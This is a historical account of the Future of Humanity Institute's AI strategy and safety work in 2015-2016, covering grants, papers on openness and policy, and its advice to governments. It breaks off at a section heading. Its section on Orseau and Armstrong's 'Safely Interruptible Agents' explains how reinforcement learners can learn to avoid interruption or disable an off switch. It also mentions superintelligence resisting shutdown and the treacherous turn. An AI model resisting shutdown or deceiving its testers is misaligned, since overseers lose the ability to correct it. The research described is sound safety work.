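*CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015) announced on 15 January that Musk had given $10 million for research, most of it technical. Musk said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who considered safety important. He already advised the centre, a Cambridge group similar to FHI, so the letter probably did not introduce him to the danger, but it may have persuaded him that capable people would do the work if somebody paid for it.

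The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about $6 million of the gift in a first round. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for individual projects and $500,000 to $1.5 million for research centres. Short proposals were due on 1 March, and applicants who passed the first screening had until 17 May to send full ones. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence before a panel ranked them.

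The project grants were open to many subjects, from software verification to law and economics, while FLI wanted the centres to focus on AI policy, including forecasting. They were to compare possible policies by how well they would reduce risk, whether anyone could check and enforce compliance, and how easily the policies could adapt. For example, a worldwide legal limit on certain computers might reduce risk a great deal, but governments might refuse to adopt it, whereas a voluntary industry guideline is easier to adopt but firms may ignore it. Most of a centre's work would be forecasting how AI would develop under different policies.

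Nearly 300 applicants sought grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 because it thought that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. On a call in 2011, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had doubted that anyone could do useful work on AI safety so early. Dario Amodei, who had also been on that call, now sat on FLI's review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

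Open Philanthropy, which was helping to pay for the policy centre, also worried that drawing attention to AI risk might lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected the research to make this less likely on balance.

On 1 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total as $6.5 million. Bostrom's centre was the only one to win a grant, and it received the maximum of $1.5 million. If the total was $7 million, the other 36 awards averaged about $150,000, a tenth as much. FLI had expected to spend roughly 20% of the money on policy, and this grant alone slightly exceeded that.

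FHI also won two smaller grants. Owain Evans planned to write algorithms that infer people's preferences from their behavior, even when they procrastinate or act on impulse. Owen Cotton-Barratt planned to model how to divide money between safety work that is useful soon and work that is useful later. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers won $1.8 million altogether, about a quarter of the money awarded.

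The people involved were closely connected. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and the Cambridge centre that shared the main award, and Musk advised that centre. Daniel Dewey was still a research fellow at FHI when he attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes him as "highly involved" in helping FLI run the competition. These ties make the award weaker evidence of outside approval than a grant of the same size from a general research council, but they do not show that the reviewers favoured FHI. Few groups had studied long-term AI policy, so almost any qualified applicant would have known the organisers.

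### What FHI promised

Bostrom's application proposed a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy". The application's 190-word summary, in the Future of Life Institute's document of the same name, is more direct about policy than *Superintelligence*. The centre would "develop policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others" and "formulate, analyze, and test policy and regulatory approaches" before the technology existed.

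The argument for starting early relies on the example of nuclear fission, where policy came after the technology and the delay led to catastrophic risks. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into effect, so researchers would have to develop them before anyone could build a superintelligence. This is differential technological development, with a policy instead of the antiviral drug as the protection to be developed first. The summary also lists irresponsible governments among the dangers of "unregulated and unconstrained development", although governments were also supposed to enact the centre's policies.

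The history of fission supports only part of this argument. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima and three years before the first Soviet test, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. The plan failed mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. A ready policy is of limited use if rivals will not accept it. Bostrom's partial answer, in his book, is that countries should find it easier to agree before they know which of them will win. That is a reason to negotiate early as well as to do research early.

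But in May 2015, the month when full proposals were due, Bostrom remarked that treaties on AI were premature. He could consistently hold both views if researchers were to prepare policies and governments were to adopt them later. The timing is still a problem, because if a strategy takes thirty years to implement, governments need to begin thirty years before superintelligence arrives, and nobody knew when that would be.

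By this point FHI was hard to describe as purely academic, because it had accepted money to design rules for other people to adopt, with regulation explicitly among the options. But it was not running a policy push either, since the summary does not propose a particular law or a campaign to pass one. Designing policies in advance could have led to either scholarly papers or lobbying.

The funder also influenced the wording. FLI had asked for centres on AI policy and had listed mandatory regulation among the subjects to study, so applicants had good reason to promise policies. FLI also required a summary that lay readers could understand, which left little room for Bostrom's usual qualifications. When FLI announced the award, the centre's title no longer included "Policy", and the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015)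 uses the shorter version. FHI settled on the name Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC). FLI kept the original title on its own page for the project, and FHI soon advertised a post in AI policy, so the change probably did not signal a retreat from policy.

The centre did not produce finished policies quickly. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) includes an article, apparently added in 2018, in which Jade Leung, a researcher in the governance programme that grew out of SAIRC, says the group still lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". She blamed the degree of uncertainty, which remained after three years of work and was also Bostrom's reason for putting analysis first.

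### One centre at two universities

SAIRC's other half was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded at Cambridge in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh linked it to FHI, where he had been administrator and had managed the Future Technology programme before becoming CSER's first executive director. He and Bostrom led SAIRC together, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), but Bostrom was its director and the principal investigator on the grant.

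The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) says the grant of about £1 million was for "policy and technical research" and would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The field was small enough in 2015 that this did not require a large budget. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of FHI and MIRI at about $1 million each and mentions only a couple of other new organisations. Over three years, SAIRC's grant came to $500,000 a year, half of FHI's budget, though FHI had to share the work with Cambridge.

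FHI began recruiting in December. Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, lists three SAIRC fellowships, all based at FHI, with a deadline of noon on 6 January 2016:

| Post | Background wanted | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Computer science, mathematics or statistics | Improve proposed solutions to the control problem |
| AI policy | Economics, political science, other social science or risk analysis | Assess the effects of future technologies and analyse policy options |
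| AI strategy | Science, technology or philosophy, with no fixed discipline | Study technologies that are possible but not yet developed, and how they might affect AI |

The first post was purely technical, although the published summary describes the centre's work almost entirely in terms of policy. FHI was willing to hire a strong mathematician or machine-learning researcher with no experience of AI safety, provided they would switch to it. In 2012 FHI had needed a special donation to create a fellowship in machine superintelligence, but now it could advertise for three kinds of AI specialist at once.

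Kumar's page and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence date SAIRC's start to 2015, while Sandberg dates it to 2016. FLI awarded the money in July 2015 and expected most of its projects to start by September, but SAIRC was still advertising its fellowships at the end of the year. Its policy fellow, Miles Brundage, joined in 2016, and its first papers and workshops date from that spring. The start date depends on whether one counts from the grant or from the arrival of staff.

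### Who paid for FHI

Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to the insurer Amlin and 20% to private donors. His figures for these sources total about £4.2 million and do not include the FLI awards or a €2 million grant from the European Research Council.

| Source | Amount | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, original grants | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Founding and running the institute |
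| Martin School, Future Technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | Long-term effects of technology, including AI |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Various |
| FLI | $1.8 million | Awarded in 2015 | SAIRC and two smaller AI projects |
| ERC | €2 million | Awarded by December 2015 | Decisions about catastrophic risk |

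At the exchange rates of the time, the last two grants were worth about £2.7 million. In roughly a year, FHI had won almost two-thirds as much as it had received from all other sources since 2005. Including the new grants reduces the Martin School's share of the total from 60% to under 40%. FHI would spend the money over several years, so its annual budget did not rise as steeply.

The Oxford Martin School's money mattered most early on, because it paid for a research group that had no track record and did not fit any one discipline. The School's own accounts differ on when this support ended. *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that direct funding stopped in 2012, whereas *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The later date probably includes the Future Technology programme.

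Amlin paid for research on a problem in its own industry. Insurers often use the same few computer models to estimate losses from hurricanes and other disasters, so an error in one model can lead many firms to make the same mistake at once and leave them unable to pay. Banks had made similar mistakes before the financial crisis of 2007–08. FHI and Amlin studied how this could happen to insurers and by 2015 had devised a way of scoring a firm's exposure. Sandberg thinks the project was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry, and calls the work useful but "not a natural fit". FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute. A fifth of the income in Sandberg's breakdown went to this subject, which was only indirectly related to AI, while AI was becoming FHI's main interest.

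The ERC grant was closer to FHI's older work on existential risk. It funded UnPrEDICT, a programme to find a better guide than the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action that might cause serious harm even if the evidence is uncertain. That principle gives little help when both action and inaction could be disastrous, as Bostrom believed they could be with superintelligence. FHI advertised a fellowship in the programme alongside the SAIRC posts. The fellow could study AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biotechnology.

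This growth was only partly due to the book. Sandberg says that funding increased substantially after its success, and Oxford's press release also connected the two. But an ERC grant depends on academic review, and Musk gave his money to FLI, so FHI still had to compete for a share. Although the book made its subject and author famous, FHI was a credible applicant because it had published papers for a decade and was part of Oxford.

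The largest grant went to Cambridge. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, more than FHI had raised from all sources combined since 2005. CSER and Cambridge's humanities research centre had developed the proposal, and the philosopher Huw Price became director. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, as partners. The centre's researchers would study both the short-term and long-term effects of AI. FHI took part in the centre and received a share of the money, which Bostrom said would let it expand its own research.

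The Leverhulme grant is better evidence than Musk's gift that the subject had become respectable, because the Trust did not belong to the small circle of people already worried about AI. It also shows how much an established funder would spend when offered a broad academic programme covering AI's opportunities as well as its dangers.

FHI still had little money that it could spend as it liked. In early 2017 its income and expenses were each about £1 million a year. Most of the income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and its unrestricted reserves of about £327,000 would cover roughly four months of expenses. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), larger reserves might allow FHI to make a job offer without waiting to hear about a grant, or to keep a researcher on between grants.

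## Research on AI strategy and safety in 2016

FHI grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people, including research associates and support staff. Bostrom wrote one paper on whether AI developers should share their work and another, with two co-authors, on what any policy for superintelligence should achieve. FHI's technical researchers tried to show machine learning specialists that safety could be studied using definitions and proofs.

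### Kinds of openness

OpenAI, which Musk had helped found, took its name from the idea of sharing AI widely. Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked whether sharing AI widely would be good for the world in the long run. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. DeepMind's three founders were among those who commented on his drafts. The journal *Global Policy* published a peer-reviewed version in February 2017.

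Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. A developer can also be open about its data, its safety methods, what its systems can do, or its goals. Each kind of openness is a matter of degree. In 2016 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their research at conferences and gave away some of their software, but they could have been much more open, for instance by putting webcams in their laboratories so that outsiders could follow meetings.

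### The short-term case for openness

One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so giving away existing code lets more people benefit at almost no cost. Bostrom expected the effect to be small, however, because so much was already public.

Over a longer period, openness might slow research. A company that cannot keep its ideas to itself earns less from them, so it may invest less in finding new ones. Bostrom thought some incentives would remain. The inventor of an idea has a head start even without secrecy, and a mining company that finds a better way to reach its own ore still profits if rivals copy the method. Talented young researchers also want to publish to make their names, so a company that forbids it will struggle to hire them. This helps explain why competing companies shared so much.

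Bostrom argued that one developer's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress, while a rule requiring openness from everyone might speed it up or slow it down. Even the first effect is uncertain, because in an economic model he cited, a philanthropist's free research can reduce commercial research by more than it adds.

Bostrom expected faster progress to be good in the short and medium term. For example, driverless cars might eventually prevent most of the world's 1.2 million annual road deaths. He wanted policymakers to monitor autonomous weapons and surveillance, but he treated job losses as a familiar effect of automation, which had made people much richer after some painful transitions. This reasoning assumed that AI would resemble earlier technologies, an assumption he dropped when discussing superintelligence.

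### How openness shortens a lead

Bostrom was concerned with two long-term problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He thought openness in AI development would affect both mainly by narrowing the gaps between teams racing to build superintelligence. If everyone had the same algorithms, teams would differ only in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front.

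A close race is dangerous if some of the safety work can't be done until the AI is nearly finished. Suppose this work takes six months. A developer with an eight-month lead can pause to do it and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to two months, the same pause puts the developer four months behind, and the team that overtakes it may skip the work altogether. If enough teams are close behind, at least one of them will probably skip it.

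The same applies to precautions that make an AI less capable. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, its developer can rely on it only while rivals are far behind. With a long enough lead, the developer might have time to arrange an international agreement to keep anyone from launching the unsafe version. In FHI's 2013 race model, a longer lead also allows more safety. But a lead helps only if the developer uses it to take precautions, and a secretive company might prefer to use it to gain profit or power.

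The gap between open and closed AI affects whether a leading developer can pause without losing its lead. If the best freely available system trails the leader by less than the length of the pause, its users could catch up while the leader waits. Secrecy does not guarantee a long lead either, because closed developers may be almost level with one another.

### Who might win an open race

Musk hoped that openness would stop a small group from taking control of advanced AI. Bostrom agreed that on the whole it probably would, but in a footnote he used a simple model to show how openness could help such a group succeed.

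Suppose that building the AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has a probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

of finding a given idea, and p^k of finding them all. A team of n people has a probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

for each idea, and q^k for all of them. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

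If ry = 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, their chances of finding all three are about 0.09% and 25%, so the team is roughly 290 times as likely to do it. If open research has already supplied two of the ideas, the team is less than seven times as likely to find the last one. Openness therefore gives a small group a much better chance against a large one. If there is also plenty of spare computing power, the small group may be able to use the last idea to take control before anyone can respond.

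Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness helps whoever can buy the most computers, usually rich countries and large companies. He could not say whether computing power or ideas would be scarcer.

Bostrom doubted that openness would lead to many AIs that kept one another in check, as some people hoped. AIs built from the same public code might share the same flaw, and competition among modern humans had not protected the other human species that once lived alongside them. He also worried about a world with many independent powers and no way to coordinate them. In such a world, somebody would eventually release a destructive microbe if such microbes became cheap to engineer and remained expensive to defend against.

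### Which kinds of openness to favour

One clear safety advantage of openness is that outsiders may notice problems developers have missed. Developers quickly learn whether their AI can do a task, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Sharing can also reduce the pressure to hurry, since a developer who expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners.

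Bostrom therefore judged each kind of openness separately:

| What developers share | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but risky near the end of the race |
| Data | Much like source code, with added concerns about privacy |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, as long as it does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
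| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and helps projects with widely attractive goals |

A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing freely at first and stopping when AI becomes dangerous. But rivals cannot rely on a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it when it would lose the most by sharing. OpenAI later became much less open. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it had trained the model.

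Whether openness about code and science is good overall depends on whose interests count. As in *Superintelligence*, people who care mainly about those now alive have a strong reason to want advanced AI soon. They may also welcome a closer race to develop it, because that would probably spread the benefits more widely.

For someone who gives future generations equal weight, the main question is how openness affects the total risk of existential catastrophe. A few years' delay matters little by comparison, so the strongest consideration becomes the loss of the chance to pause, which counts against openness. Bostrom did not say which moral view was right. His practical suggestions, which mostly avoid the disagreement, include joint research ventures, companies owning shares in one another, and a neutral organisation that could monitor progress and help rivals coordinate.

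### What any policy should achieve

In December 2016 Bostrom released a working paper with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, addressed governments, AI companies, investors and non-profit groups. Desiderata are features that a good policy should have. The 2018 revision, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, lists twelve of them:

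| Area | What a good policy would provide |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Steady progress towards the benefits of superintelligence; safe AI; drastic action if the world needs it to avert a catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone; modest funding for a wide range of values; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | Protection for digital minds that can suffer; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
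| Process | Wise and technically informed decision-makers; the ability to act quickly; rules that can adapt |

The three wanted to reach people with different politics, so they asked how superintelligence should change the weight people already give to goals such as equality and liberty, without trying to settle how much those goals matter. They called this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point. Here, each point stands for a political position, and its arrow shows which way the prospect of superintelligence should move that position.

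Basic income is one of their examples. Paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would take only 5% of the world's output if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. Even someone who opposes a basic income today might then think it worth the small cost. Similarly, if a country became so rich that 0.1% of its income could end world poverty, whether it gave anything would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

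They also turned Bostrom's fairness argument for the common good principle into a test for policies. Under this test, even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should receive some of the gains from it, because she shares the risk.

Some of the problems would be new to politicians. If digital people could vote, one of them might make a million copies of itself and win an election. A society would have to deny some people an equal vote, limit copying, or let those who could afford the most copies buy power. If an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's consent to a contract would no longer show that the contract was acceptable. One suggested remedy is to count consent only if the person had their own AI adviser.

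The twelve aims can conflict. Fast progress may leave less time for safety. The drastic action Bostrom and colleagues have in mind might include worldwide surveillance or suppressing scientific knowledge, and a government could abuse either. They do not say how much of one aim to give up for another, so two governments could accept the whole list and pass opposite laws.

Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals to later research, explaining that a proposal has to fit the powers, resources and political limits of a particular government or company. Their method also made it difficult to propose laws, because writing a law means choosing between values on which they were trying to stay neutral.

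SAIRC's grant application had promised much more than this, namely policies for governments and companies to enact. The Future of Life Institute's money nevertheless helped pay for the paper. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a LessWrong post, expressed uncertainty about the paper's purpose and guessed that Bostrom was setting up a policy group for Dafoe to lead. Dafoe later led FHI's Governance of AI Program. The paper makes more sense as a list of topics for such a group than as advice to government ministers.

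### New staff and a politics group

SAIRC's policy fellow, Miles Brundage, was a doctoral student at Arizona State University who studied the social side of science and technology. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) had reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*. Brundage joined FHI in July 2016 and built a game-theoretic model of openness, then began turning it into a computer simulation. Bostrom had listed many conflicting effects of openness, and a simulation could show how they combine under particular assumptions.

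Jan Leike took the post in machine learning. He had written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by rewarding them for what they do. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced that he was working with OpenAI and DeepMind on how such a program should behave if the rewards become rare or stop because nobody is supervising it. He left for DeepMind before the end of the year but remained an FHI research associate. FHI lost a full-time researcher, but his move partly served its aim of building a field by bringing a safety specialist to a leading AI company.

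Dafoe and Flynn set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group to help researchers and political actors choose good strategies for AI. By the end of 2016 it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, which made it larger than FHI. In other strategy work, Toby Ord drafted a paper on the lessons of the atomic bomb, and Dafoe, Katja Grace and John Salvatier completed the 2016 survey of AI researchers mentioned above.

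Brundage was also helping to organise a workshop with Cambridge on "bad actors", people who might use AI to harm or oppress others. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) planned it for February 2017 and had confirmed participants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Most of FHI's earlier work on AI was about machines that escape human control. But a criminal or a dictator could do harm with AI that worked as intended and was much weaker than a superintelligence, so FHI could work on this subject with people who doubted that superintelligence was coming.

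### Winning over machine-learning researchers

In a January 2017 talk, Bostrom (2017) named three tasks for making advanced AI turn out well: to "solve intelligence", to find methods of control that still work as AI becomes more capable, and to solve the problem of governing it. DeepMind already described its mission as solving intelligence. FHI worked on the other two, but its work on control would have little effect if the people building AI ignored it.

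Many AI researchers were sceptical. Bostrom was an unusually controversial guest when he spoke at a major AI conference in Phoenix in 2016. That year the AI100 project, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, published a report saying that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the report added that such robots were probably not even possible. Armstrong blamed the scepticism partly on the fact that AI safety was new and few people in machine learning knew much about it.

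FHI responded by doing research that these specialists could judge by their own standards. Its staff took part in the main machine-learning conferences. Leike won the best student paper prize at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) for work with three co-authors, including Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. They studied Thompson sampling, in which a program picks one of its theories about the world at random, favouring the more likely ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. They showed that such a program eventually learns to act well in a very wide range of environments.

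At the same conference, Leike and two MIRI researchers presented a solution to a long-standing problem in game theory. Players who learn about one another need to start with beliefs that allow for what the others will actually do, but this is hard to arrange when each player's plans depend on everyone else's. These papers were good evidence that people worried about AI could do serious mathematics, but weaker evidence that the danger was real, because reviewers did not have to believe in the danger to accept the papers.

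Owain Evans led work closer to everyday safety problems, including a study of programs that must incur a penalty to see their rewards. Because a human supervisor's time is limited, a useful program has to learn when to ask for feedback. Evans and his co-authors presented this study and a paper on human oversight at workshops of the field's largest conference. Evans also ran an internship programme that brought machine-learning students to FHI.

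FHI's closest partner in industry was DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Researchers from FHI and DeepMind met weekly to discuss technical safety and held monthly seminars that alternated between Oxford and London. These meetings gave FHI regular access to one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world, which would have been hard for an outside campaign to get.

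FHI also worked with MIRI. Ten of MIRI's members came to Oxford in May for a week-long workshop on the control problem. In May and June the two groups held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. More than fifty people from 25 institutions attended, about fifteen on a typical day.

### Safely interruptible agents

The best-known result of the collaboration with DeepMind was Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which examined how switching off a machine can affect what it learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half of the time, and then a human has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The human wanted only to keep it dry, but has taught it to avoid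 the more important job. A more capable machine might learn to disable its off switch.

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving a machine extra reward to make up for an interruption. He and Orseau now tried a simpler method, in which an interruption would temporarily take over the machine's actions, as if it had chosen them itself, and the machine would learn in a way that ignored the takeover. They call a learning program, or agent, *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions.

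Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Q-learning therefore updates its estimates as if the agent will take its best action next, even if a human is about to force a different one.

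Sarsa moves its estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next. If a human forces it to stop, the lost reward lowers the estimate, and the agent learns to avoid situations where this happens.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 at every step where somebody might. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the first option is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If at least half of the time interruptions stop the agent from earning, the second option is worth no more than 1.75. An agent using the learning algorithm Sarsa then learns to stay away, while one using Q-learning still learns that the second option is better. A small change fixes Sarsa by updating its estimate with the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

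| Learning method | Is it safely interruptible? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes |
| Sarsa | No |
| Safe Sarsa, the repaired version | Yes |
| An ideal agent that can learn any predictable environment a computer could simulate | Yes, in a weaker sense and after small changes |
| Policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly | Orseau and Armstrong did not know |

Omohundro and Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence might resist shutdown to protect its expected rewards. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong described an ideal agent that learns extremely well but does not learn to prevent interruptions. Nobody could build this agent, because it would need unlimited computing power. It does not refute Bostrom, who had never said that every intelligent machine would resist, but it shows that great ability to learn need not lead to resistance.

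The result has serious limits. The agent must keep trying different actions to learn, so the off switch has to fail occasionally. In one arrangement that works for Q-learning, the chance of failure is c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in its current situation and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the switch fails 10% of the time after the agent has been there a hundred times and 1% after ten thousand. Designers can choose a smaller c, but then the agent gets fewer chances to learn what it would do without interruptions.

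The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. This rules out permanent mistakes, including the disasters that worried FHI most. The guarantees apply only in the long run, and they assume that the designers chose the right rewards. An agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to break its off switch, but it might do so by accident because it has no reason to be careful with it.

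Safe interruptibility still had practical uses. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth might switch it off and carry it back whenever it wandered out of bounds, but they would not want it to rely on these interruptions once it was on Mars. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by other researchers, extended the work to several agents that learn together, which is harder because interrupting one agent changes what the others experience.

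Orseau and Armstrong presented "Safely Interruptible Agents" at UAI in June 2016. Over a hundred media articles mentioned the paper, and the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg pinned it to their Twitter pages. MIRI (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic". The paper was about how interruptions affect learning and did not provide an off switch that would stop any AI.

It is hard to tell how much FHI changed DeepMind's research. *AI*, the University of Oxford's case study for Britain's 2021 research assessment, lists the paper among six key works and says DeepMind acknowledged the value of FHI's research. Its evidence for the latter is a friendly remark by Orseau, the paper's co-author, in an FHI press release. The weekly meetings and Leike's move to DeepMind are better evidence that the company took the subject seriously, although Legg and Hassabis had been interested in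 it for years.

### The argument with Oren Etzioni

The public argument about superintelligence continued despite the technical papers. In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* claiming that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He objected that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from opinion surveys. He then conducted his own survey and argued that its results refuted Bostrom's.

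Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the book was influential because it explained the danger, not because of its survey figures, and that Etzioni had missed this. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they also criticised the design of his survey and called his interpretation of it misleading. They found his results similar to those of Müller and Bostrom.

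Most respondents to Etzioni's survey chose "more than 25 years" for the arrival of superintelligence. This is compatible with Müller and Bostrom's results, in which the most cited AI authors gave a median date of 2050 for machines that could do most human jobs and expected superintelligence later. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about the date than about what it implied. Etzioni took a distant date as a reason not to worry, whereas Bostrom thought the control problem might take decades to solve and that work on it should therefore begin early.

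A survey about when experts expect superintelligence also cannot show whether they think it would be dangerous, because someone may expect it in a century and still fear it. Etzioni responded constructively and apologized, and the magazine's editors added his response to the end of Dafoe and Russell's article.

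## Advice to governments, 2014–2016

FHI's researchers had advised officials since the institute's early years, and the Oxford Martin School pressed its institutes to show how their work could matter to policy. From 2014 FHI's researchers put more of this advice in writing. In their 2014 papers for policymakers and their 2016 testimony to the British Parliament, they mostly asked for study, coordination and institutions that could act later. They did not ask anyone to slow AI research or ban any kind of AI system. They did propose some binding rules, mostly for dangerous research in general, and the only detailed rules for a single field concerned biology.

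### Four technologies in one brief

In September 2014, Bostrom, Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and four colleagues from Oxford and Cambridge wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's twelve-page policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks*. It covers synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), manufacturing without central factories, and artificial general intelligence.

The seven authors began with nuclear weapons. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki only six years after Einstein warned President Roosevelt, so a government that waits until a technology is nearly ready may act too late. They also explained why governments tend to wait. Everyone benefits when one country reduces a global risk, so each country is tempted to leave it to others. Regulation costs a few industries a great deal and helps everyone else a little, so the authors expected most lobbying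 to oppose it. Future generations have the most to lose, but they cannot vote.

They then estimated what protection would be worth. World output of $70 trillion a year, discounted at 3%, gives all future economic activity a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. A 10% risk of catastrophe over a century is about 0.1% a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of that value, the expected loss each year would be

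0.1% × 10% × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion.

The 10% figure came from FHI's 2008 conference questionnaire, which its organisers had told readers not to take too seriously, and the $200 billion figure is no more reliable.

The brief's proposals fall into four groups:

| Kind of request | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Study | Pay scientists to report on dangers in their own fields; commission a review like the Stern Review; include these risks in national risk registers; use prediction markets to forecast technology |
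| Capacity | Develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many diseases; plan for emergencies; let scientists report safety concerns anonymously; subsidise safe virtual environments for developing and testing AI |
| Coordination | Propose UN guidance on openness between governments about dangerous technologies; give developing countries safe technologies in exchange for monitoring |
| Binding rules | Make institutes that do dangerous research insure against catastrophic accidents; register researchers in the most dangerous fields; make DNA synthesis companies screen orders and check customers; give a government body oversight of public funding for the riskiest research |

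The virtual test environments are the only proposal specifically about AI. They offer little protection against the treacherous turn that Bostrom had just described in *Superintelligence*, but they could catch accidents in systems too simple to deceive their testers.

The rules on insurance and registration could in principle have applied to AI laboratories, since the brief does not list the fields it considers dangerous. It also mentions limiting research as a way to reduce risk, but its example of research in need of regulation is a Dutch experiment that produced an airborne form of bird flu. Biology was easier to regulate because people could already identify some of the danger. Companies could buy software that checked DNA orders for toxic or infectious sequences, but nobody in 2014 could have written a similar check for dangerous AI programs. The seven acknowledged that many of the risks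 were too poorly understood, or too distant, for them to be confident in policies against a specific outcome.

In March 2016, FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues developed the insurance proposal in a working paper on using liability insurance for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. When the researchers could identify which research was risky, they were willing to have governments make it more expensive.

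### A chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser

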